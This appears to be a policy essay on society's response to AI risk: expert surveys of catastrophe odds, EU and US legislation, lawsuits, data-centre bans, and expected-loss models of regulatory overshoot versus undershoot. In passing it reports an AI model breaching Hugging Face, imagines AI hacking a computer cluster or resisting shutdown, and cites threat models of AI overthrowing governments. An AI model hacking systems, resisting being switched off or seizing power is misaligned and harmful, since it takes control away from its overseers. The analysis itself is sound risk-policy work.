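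Famous researchers' estimates are no more help than averages, because they vary so widely. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates as 10–20%, 20% and under 0.01%, so the highest is at least 2,000 times the lowest.

Some of the estimates cover different time periods and rest on different assumptions. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepts Williams's figure could still expect humanity to survive if they thought governments would act.

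In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The 111 respondents tended to fall into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that people could always turn off. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

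The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the arguments. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off, or knew only the name. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining such concepts. That would help if people are calm because they don't know the arguments, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who already find AI frightening have more reason to read about the danger. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field worked.

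### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts partly determines how serious the danger appears. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but many chose the field because they were already worried, and their careers depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Academic and industry researchers know more about building AI, but few people spend years on a technology they expect to be disastrous. In Field's survey, agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among people in industry.

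Self-selection can produce very large differences. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed started from an average of 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. Expert samples can also include people who don't describe themselves as experts. In Brauner's sample, 62 of the 119 said they had basic knowledge or were well informed.

Developers also have a financial interest, and 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A company gains if customers and regulators think its product is safe, as the makers of leaded petrol did. Some critics suspect that AI companies also gain from frightening predictions, because a technology that could replace every office worker sounds like a good investment. Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs* reports this suspicion about the warnings on jobs. The suspicion is less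 convincing when employees call for rules that would slow their own employer down.

Superforecasters have no obvious stake in how dangerous AI is judged to be. They also have a good record on events a year or two away, though that accuracy may not carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which their median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, compared with 6% for specialists. The two groups disagreed most about AI. By 2026, superforecasters were slightly more worried than AI experts about a smaller AI disaster, defined as 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

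Results also depend on what a survey counts as a disaster. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a study of 272 experts, including academics, policymakers, safety specialists and corporate risk managers. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

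1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only about a one-in-four chance of its smaller disaster by 2031. The risks are surely not independent, which brings the two estimates closer together. But in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of privacy. Axios summarised the result for weapons and cyberattacks as a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions", which doesn't make clear that a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could also have counted.

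It makes more sense to use a separate standard for each danger. Labour economists with payroll data can judge claims about jobs better than AI researchers, and grid operators know more about electricity. For extinction, no group has both the relevant knowledge and a record of being right, so the spread of opinion is more informative than any average.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Surveys of expert opinion about AI can be out of date by the time they are published. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, notes that Brauner and colleagues collected their data in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release and three years before the final article appeared. The largest survey of AI researchers also dates from 2023, and some of its answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting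 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median predicted date differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question described machines outperforming people at every task or automating every occupation.

Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. In the biological risk study, most experts expected AI not to match the team of virologists until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

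These errors don't show that the experts were equally wrong about danger, since a more capable model can also be better at detecting attacks or designing vaccines. But many of their estimates of harm depended on how soon they expected AI to reach certain abilities. In Field's survey, 42% of experts agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Experts who were calm in 2025 because of that belief now have less reason to be.

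## What alarm has changed in AI law and policy

Most Americans tell pollsters they want strict rules on AI, but Congress has not passed a general AI law. The broadest binding one is European, and the American restrictions that have spread fastest apply to data centers.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so alarm about chatbots cannot have prompted the proposal. That alarm may explain why governments and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, before the law was published in July 2024.

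The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, including scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Companies that use AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, must manage the risks, keep records and have a person oversee the system. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

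In June 2026 the EU amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, it postponed them by a year, to August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason. Two standards bodies had until April 2025 to spell out how companies could comply. They missed that deadline and a second one in August, and the first standard did not appear until October 2026.

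According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendment eased some duties for smaller organisations but added restrictions on AI that makes sexual images of children or non-consensual intimate deepfakes. The new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. That may be right, but most of those rules do not apply yet, so nobody can compare their burden with the harm they prevent. The delay left in place the duties on the most powerful models, which could cause the disasters experts fear most.

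### The states and Washington

American states have moved faster than Congress. A California law on frontier models (the most advanced ones), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York passed a similar law in December 2025 that takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours. Colorado passed a broader law against discrimination by AI in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes the Colorado law as the test case for whether the federal government can stop states from regulating AI.

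The first big attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

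Congress could override state AI laws, and some members have proposed national safety rules in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the act would require independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

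Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, which Smith (2026) suggests in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

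The lack of a national law looks like an undershoot. Suppose audits and incident reports cost $1 billion a year, or $5 billion in total by 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts saw about a one-in-four chance that by then AI would cause a disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If the loss were $100 billion, the expected harm would be $25 billion, and the rules would be worth having if they prevented a fifth of it. A disaster that killed 50 people and did little other damage would justify much less spending. But the calculation also leaves out losses above $100 billion, which would justify more.

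### Calls from inside the industry

Some people building AI want stricter rules than Congress has considered. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law requiring frontier companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working in their offices. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

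Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry shapes rules to suit itself, often by burdening competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because compliance costs weigh most on small companies. A $50 million annual bill would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. Limiting the law to frontier companies, as Amodei proposes, would remove much of that problem, although a newcomer would still face the cost once it reached the frontier.

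The waiting period would not obviously help the leader. If one American company is six months ahead of another and each must wait 90 days when it reaches the same point, the gap remains six months. A Chinese company that was also six months behind but did not have to wait would end up only three months behind. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably ask for something else. Even if Anthropic gained from the plan, that would not make the plan bad. DuPont supported limits on CFCs when it expected to sell the replacements, and the limits were still right.

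### An investigation, a lawsuit and a compact

Officials and campaigners have also tried to use existing laws. In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as misleading claims about safety, but Congress never gave it the job of deciding which models are too dangerous to build. Anthropic has said the investigation could be costly and change how the company designs its models.

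On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity. The suit was only three weeks old in early December. If it succeeded, its effect would depend largely on what the companies had to prove before they could resume, since no AI company could supply the full certainty that the Philippine court wanted for Golden Rice.

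Britain is trying diplomacy before legislation. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain plans to pursue it when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. The compact is not yet binding, whereas the Montreal Protocol worked partly because it set specific limits and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

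### Data centres

Local governments have been much quicker. By early October, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) reports that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures by 4 November and favoured tighter controls in 46.

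Most of these measures are temporary. In July New York became the first state to impose a pause, stopping environmental permits for the largest new data centres for up to a year while officials write rules. Memphis's council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause and then passed a 135-day one. Boise approved a pause in November, although nobody had applied to build a very large centre there. Woodford County went further in September, becoming the first in Kentucky to adopt a permanent ban (Urbano, 2026, *Data Centers*).

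Local pauses on data centers have stopped very little so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found that local restrictions would probably delay only three, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three projects total about 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts that the firm expects to open in 2027. Many pauses don't cover a project's site, don't affect the permit it still needs, or aren't in force when it needs that permit.

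State action could matter more. In September Texas froze permits from its environmental agency. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, call a long freeze the biggest risk to their forecast. They expect the United States to add 62 gigawatts in 2028, nearly 30% of it in Texas. A freeze that ended in December would cause a fairly short interruption, but one that lasted until new laws took effect could run for almost a year.

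A short pause on building data centres can be sensible where they are straining the grid or the water supply, much as biologists' pause in 1974 gave them time to write rules. But such a pause does little about the dangers of AI that experts rank highest. A model can help a hacker just as easily from servers in another county. If enough places refused data centres, AI progress might slow, which some campaigners would welcome, but the models that companies did build would be no safer.

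A city council can refuse a building permit but has no practical way to regulate the training of a model, so the number of local bans does not prove that people are alarmed about the wrong thing. Congress has power over both construction and training, so its choices are better evidence of what concerns politicians. In September, while the eleven AI bills waited, the House passed a bill about data centres' effect on energy costs. It would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need, the Associated Press reported. That measure addresses a real harm more precisely than a ban would. Its passage also suggests that politicians act more readily on electricity costs than on catastrophic risks.

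### Why opinion has not become law

How much voters cared explains this pattern fairly well. Congress did little about AI, which drove few votes in congressional elections, while local councils acted within months once data centres became a major local issue. But the EU passed the AI Act even though its public also ranked AI below many other problems, so legislation does not always require strong public concern.

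Lobbying probably matters too. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to oppose candidates who wanted strict state rules. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. But companies have not always got what they wanted. Technology companies wanted Congress to override state laws in 2025, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously, and data-centre developers lost nearly every local vote. Lobbyists seem most effective when few voters are paying attention, so this explanation is hard to separate from the first.

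Rivalry with China is a stronger argument against pausing AI development than against requiring audits. A company can report a serious incident within 15 days without losing its lead, and China has itself required security reviews of many public chatbots since 2023. The rivalry may therefore explain why the US government has resisted slowing AI development, but not why transparency bills have stalled.

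Legislatures are usually slow. The AI Act took more than three years, and the FRONTIER Act was less than five months old in early December. But Congress passed the 1962 drug amendments within three months of the front-page story about Frances Kelsey, because Senator Kefauver already had a bill. Several AI bills are now in a similar position, and a disaster could quickly turn one of them into law, whether or not the bill addressed the cause.

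The dispute over state laws also makes a federal audit law harder to pass. Some people who want national audits would rather have no federal law than one that overrides California's. Some companies will accept audits only if they no longer have to follow different rules in each state. Both groups can favour safety rules in a poll and still oppose the same bill.

### How easily the rules can be undone

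The restrictions on nuclear power and GM crops lasted partly because nothing forced anyone to reconsider them. AI rules vary a great deal in this respect:

| Measure | If nobody acts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on high-risk uses | They take effect in December 2027 and August 2028 | Parliament and member states; the Commission can revise the list of uses |
| California's frontier law | It stays | State legislators, or Congress by overriding it |
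| New York's data-centre pause | It ends by July 2027 | The governor |
| Edmond, Oklahoma's data-centre pause | It ends on 30 June 2027 | The city council |
| Texas permit freeze | It continues | State officials |
| Woodford County's data-centre ban | It stays | The county |

An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a rule will end. Edmond's council has already extended its pause once, by a vote of 5–0. But the extension required a public vote, while Texas could keep its freeze by doing nothing. The state's grid operator aims to deliver an audit of proposed projects on 10 December, but even a favourable audit would not lift the freeze automatically.

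Europe amended the AI Act about seven months after the Commission proposed the changes, but took eight years after the 2018 court ruling to loosen its rules on gene-edited crops. The approaching deadline helped, because if Parliament and the member states had not agreed by August 2026, companies would have had to follow the high-risk rules without the standards that explained how. The rules also had few defenders with something to lose, because they had not yet taken effect. Loosening them may be much harder after 2028, when companies will have paid to comply and people will have come to rely on the protection.

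The law requires the Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and the Commission can revise the high-risk list without a new law. It can also change the threshold above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, currently 10²⁵ calculations in training. California set its threshold at 10²⁶. From 2027 a state agency must recommend updates to California's definitions every year, but only legislators can adopt them.

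A computation threshold that nobody updates could become too weak for some dangerous models and too strict for some safe ones. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ calculations in 2025 would need about 2.2 × 10²⁵ in 2027, which is below California's threshold but above Europe's. By 2028 it would need about 7 × 10²⁴, which is below both. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will also train models above the thresholds, including some that are harmless by the standards of the day.

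## Forecasting whether the response to AI will overshoot

Some forecasters expect governments to regulate AI strictly whatever campaigners do. Others fear that a frightened public will stop the technology permanently, or that few people will act until it is too late. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Strict rules by default

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) argued that society was already reacting to the danger of AI. Many stories about an AI disaster assume that it will barely react as the danger grows, which Barnett called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". AI had done little harm by then, yet President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted a summit on it, and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Barnett expected rules on AI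 to become stricter and broader as models improved.

Barnett worried more that the rules would be bad. In 1998 Congress made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people who were not infringing copyright. Some critics think the law discouraged cryptography research and made computers less secure, while doing little to stop piracy.

The record since then is mixed. Europe and some American states have passed AI laws, but Congress has not passed a general one, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. California's governor vetoed a frontier-model bill in 2024 and signed a less strict one a year later.

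Barnett's most precise forecast was a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, developers might have to test a model in a simulation or have a second model check its answers for lies. No federal law requires this yet, but only three of the forecast's eleven years have passed, so this is weak evidence against it. If the chance were the same every year, a 60% chance of a rule before 2035 would imply a 78% chance of having none by now, and a 90% chance would imply a 53% chance.

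The researcher Stefan Schubert coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for the habit of underestimating how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. One reason for the bias is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Forecasters also tend to state warnings as predictions, leaving out the words "unless somebody acts". Schubert does not deny that societies sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, as they did with leaded petrol.

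Barnett quotes Schubert's reply to a story in which a virus made with AI kills about 1,000 people and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert thought people would react much more strongly, because they understand oil spills, whereas AI is new, poorly understood and more powerful every year. In the same story, a medical AI hacks a large computer cluster. An OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was similar, yet random-sample polls that September showed little sign of rising alarm. This is only slight evidence against Schubert's view, because the breach killed nobody.

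Trevor Klee expected a much stronger reaction. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes for essays that changed its estimates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. The fund gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. Klee argued for 2% because he expected a less capable system to cause a scandal first, leading regulators to restrict AI as they restricted nuclear power after Three Mile Island. In one of his scenarios, a school's AI security system refuses to lift a lockdown during a shooting. In another, a drug cartel uses AI to invent new kinds of methamphetamine, and the Drug Enforcement Administration claims authority over all AI models.

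Lowering the probability from 20% to 2% would require a 90% chance that the backlash stops AGI that would otherwise have arrived in time. That requires four things: an early enough accident, a public that turns against AI, rules that halt development, and other countries that follow. If all four were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 97%, given the ones before it. The nuclear example doesn't justify such confidence, because many American utilities had cancelled reactors before Three Mile Island, and China resumed building them after Fukushima.

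Klee answers that China's government is so worried about rivals to its power that it would suppress AI once it saw the threat. That is plausible for chatbots that discuss politics, but less so for a technology with military uses.

### Fear of too much alarm

*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a 2023 paper by Grady and Castro for the Center for Data Innovation, describes a "Tech Panic Cycle". Few people worry about an invention at first. Then activists, threatened industries and journalists spread alarm, the public gets used to the product, and the alarmists move on to something newer. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage and asked legislators to hold off on new rules for it until the hysteria passed. Adam Thierer, another critic of precautionary regulation, made a similar case in a 2013 article on "technopanics", where he recommended education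 and adaptation ahead of bans.

Grady and Castro's examples are printed books, recorded music and films. Newspapers blamed novels for suicides in the nineteenth century and jazz for murders in the 1920s. It is easy to find such a cycle in inventions whose critics now look silly. Leaded petrol went through the same stages, except that the harm kept growing after people stopped worrying. Grady and Castro also say that governments did little to restrict the earlier inventions, so we can't tell from these cases whether rules would have outlasted the panic. Some of the alarm was about money. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records because it feared for their jobs, and it lifted the ban in return for royalties.

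AI has not followed the cycle so far. Concern in Pew's surveys has stayed at about 52% since 2023, even though many more people have used the technology. The fears may still fade, since the theory has no timetable and the panic over novels lasted most of a century. But a legislature that waited for public fear to fade could wait for decades, whether or not the danger was real.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also warned of overshoot, which is more surprising because he did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI. In 2023 he told UnHerd that AI could become so stigmatised that it would be permanently banned. He thought this was unlikely, though more likely than it had been a year earlier, and he still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was at the time.

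Part of the argument is about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Suppose advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI each carry a 10% risk of extinction. If AI comes last, humanity has to survive all three, and the total risk is 27%. If AI comes first and then protects people from the other two, the total is 10%. But if rushing AI raised its own risk from 10% to 27%, the total would be no lower than if it came last. AI may also make biological weapons easier to build before it helps anyone defend against them.

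Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive will die eventually without better medicine. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might live another 1,400. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it immediately, as opposed to never, raises life expectancy when:

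(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The model counts only people alive today, and extinction would look much worse to anyone who also cares about future generations. It also compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research progresses, the best delay is often a few months or years, ideally after companies can build such a system but before they fully deploy it.

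Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development could come too early and discredit later calls for one, push development into military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because people could decide to extend it each time the end date arrived. The risk of permanence depends on who imposes the pause. If the leading company slows down by itself, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last much longer, especially if it came out of a political movement that stigmatised superintelligence itself, and an enforced worldwide prohibition would be the hardest to end.

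The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, wolajacy (2026) makes a financial argument for hurrying in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*. According to the post, investors have funded much of AI's progress and might not come back if a pause broke their confidence, so even a short pause would probably lead to an "AI winter". Momentum does matter to investors, but they returned after earlier slumps in AI, so the argument better supports the claim that a pause would cause a long delay than the claim that the delay would be permanent.

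### Fear of too little

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They think the speed of AI progress has caught governments and voters "flat-footed", and that only an aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Two of the co-authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, want a worldwide ban. *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, a page on their website, argues that some warnings are true and others false, so one has to examine the details of each case.

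Rob Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares, also responded to Bostrom's interview. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested, and that both think never building advanced AI would be a tragedy. They disagree about how much concern it would take to get adequate precautions, because Bensinger thinks AI is more dangerous and harder to stop than Bostrom does. Mowshowitz put the chance that people would prevent AGI indefinitely at between 1% and 10%, assuming that AGI is not too hard to build and civilisation survives for a few more decades.

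Paul Christiano, who led AI safety work for the American government and recently joined OpenAI's board, fears that the response to AI will fall short of the danger within months. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can stop China from stealing them. If his estimate is even roughly right, waiting for the kind of evidence that settled the argument over lead would be a terrible plan.

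People who take the danger seriously still disagree about when to stop. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to surpass every human expert before 2029, and Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, but both think the world needs a serious plan. One argument in the conversation against pausing now is that people would still not understand the stakes. This is close to Bostrom's point about pausing too early, but Christiano's timetable would leave little time to wait.

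### What campaigners learn from protests

Charlie Harrison wrote *Go Mobilize?* in 2023 for people who want to pause AI. It examines the protests against GM food in Europe, which helped win a moratorium within a few years despite opposition from a powerful industry.

Campaigners can take some encouragement from that, but the protests worked because supermarkets and a few governments had the power to act on them. Local planning decisions give opponents of AI a similar opening, which may be why they have had more success against data centres than against models. The GM campaign was also lucky to coincide with the scare over mad cow disease. And Europeans gave up little by refusing GM crops, whereas a government that paused AI would fear falling behind its rivals. The GM campaign's success is also a warning, because the broad restrictions it won have outlasted the scare by decades.

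Research on other movements gives better evidence of cause and effect. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared American towns where it rained on the day of the Tea Party rallies in April 2009 with towns where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home but had no other obvious connection with politics. The dry towns had bigger rallies and cast more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Omar Wasow found that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans. If AI is similar, large peaceful protests would help the campaigners and violence would set them back.

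### How AI compares with earlier technologies

Governments found it easier to correct mistakes in both directions when outsiders could measure the harm. Economists and grid operators can measure AI's effects on jobs and electricity bills, so errors about those should come to light within years. Nobody can measure the danger of losing control of future AI systems this way. If governments restricted those systems, no experiment like the one with polyoma and mice could easily show that it was safe to relax the restrictions. If they did nothing, there might be no early victims to count. For the largest danger, the difficulty of measuring harm favours whatever policy is already in place, which in the United States is weak regulation.

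A ban on chatbots would probably be short-lived, because visible benefits usually make rules more lenient and most Americans have now used an AI tool. A ban on building more advanced models could last, because it would take nothing away from today's users. It would hurt patients who might have had a new treatment, but they would never know, as when a drug is delayed. People could also use existing models in place of the banned ones, much as they used saccharin in place of cyclamate.

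Rivalry between states played little part in most of the earlier cases, but it is a strong reason to expect weak rules for AI. A country that restricts its own companies may worry that another country will overtake it. Kokotajlo and Erdil conclude that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. Fear of theft adds to the problem, because Christiano thinks a company whose most advanced AI had been stolen could no longer slow down, even if it saw its own models going wrong.

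Americans' low trust in the leaders of AI companies makes stricter rules more likely. It would also make a mistaken rule harder to repeal, because much of the evidence that a model was safe would come from its developer. AI companies have raised the alarm but, unlike the biologists of 1974, have carried on working. Gardels (2026) thinks such admissions make people more anxious (*Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*), although the polls taken later that month showed little sign of this.

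Some of the AI rules that governments have already adopted are much easier to revise than others. A worldwide ban would be especially hard to revise, because if it worked, no one anywhere could show that advanced AI could be safe.

Rivalry makes a lasting worldwide ban unlikely, though the other conditions suggest that such a ban would be hard to undo. A mix of weak rules on the most advanced models and excessive restrictions on some data centres is more likely.

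### Weighing the two errors

An overshoot could be the more likely mistake and still not be the one to worry about most. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI's hazard is serious enough to justify strict rules. Governments adopt strict rules 60% of the time if it is serious and 30% of the time if it is not. The chances of the two errors are:

strict rules without a serious hazard: 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%

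weak rules with a serious hazard: 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%

Overshoot is three times as likely. But if an undershoot costs 20 times as much, its expected loss is 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, compared with 0.24 for an overshoot. These numbers are only illustrative, and some changes to them reverse the result:

| Assumption changed | Chance of overshoot | Chance of undershoot | Expected loss from overshoot | Expected loss from undershoot |
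|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 8% | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Serious hazard has a 5% chance | 28.5% | 2% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Serious hazard has a 1% chance | 29.7% | 0.4% | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Undershoot costs only twice as much as overshoot | 24% | 8% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Overshoot lasts so long that it costs ten times as much | 24% | 8% | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| Strict rules are 90% likely if the hazard is serious, 60% if not | 48% | 2% | 0.48 | 0.40 |

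With the other figures unchanged, undershoot accounts for more of the expected loss than overshoot whenever the chance of a serious hazard is above about 3.6%. The fifth row represents Bostrom's fear. Someone who thinks a mistaken ban would be permanent and would deprive humanity of most of what AI could offer can accept the 20% figure and still worry more about overshoot.

The calculation also assumes that strict rules work. If they prevented only half the harm, the 12% of cases in which governments adopt strict rules against a serious hazard would add 1.2 to the expected loss. That is five times the loss from overshoot in the starting case, which supports Barnett's view that the quality of the rules matters a great deal.

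Campaigning for more alarm would make strict rules more likely whether or not the hazard was serious. If the probability of strict rules rose by 20 points in both cases, to 80% for a serious hazard and 50% for a minor one, the total expected loss would fall from 1.84 to 1.20. If better evidence instead raised the first probability to 80% and lowered the second to 10%, the total would fall to 0.88. Better testing can therefore reduce the expected loss more than campaigning, provided that governments act on the results.

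### What a major accident would change

An accident would make strict rules more likely, as in the last row of the table, but it would also be evidence that the hazard is serious. If an accident is three times as likely when the hazard is serious as when it is not, the chance of a serious hazard would rise from 20% to 43%. With strict rules 90% likely if the hazard is serious and 60% likely if not, the chance of overshoot would be 34% and the chance of undershoot 4%. The expected loss would still be greater from undershoot (0.86) than from overshoot (0.34), although people who warned of an overreaction would probably have more examples to point to.

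The kind of accident may matter more than the number of deaths. People would see a model that engineers struggled to switch off as a warning of worse to come, even if it hurt nobody. If criminals used AI to shut down hospitals, many people might blame the criminals rather than the AI. The response would also depend on which bills were ready, as it did after thalidomide.

### Indicators to watch

A forecast of disaster can change how likely the disaster is. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 40% if people do nothing and 10% if they act, and they act only when forecasters put the chance above 30%. No single number can then be right, because any forecast above 30% makes people act and lowers the chance to 10%, while any lower forecast reassures them and leaves it at 40%. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts, which would state both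 figures and the condition for each.

The following checks would help show whether the response to AI is likely to overshoot. The numerical thresholds are judgement calls, but fixing them now prevents people from moving them later.

| Date | What to check | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| End of July 2027 | Whether New York renews its data-centre pause | Renewal without new evidence of harm would be a sign of lock-in |
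| 1 September 2027 | Whether Texas still has its permit freeze | If the grid audit was favourable, a continuing freeze would suggest overshoot |
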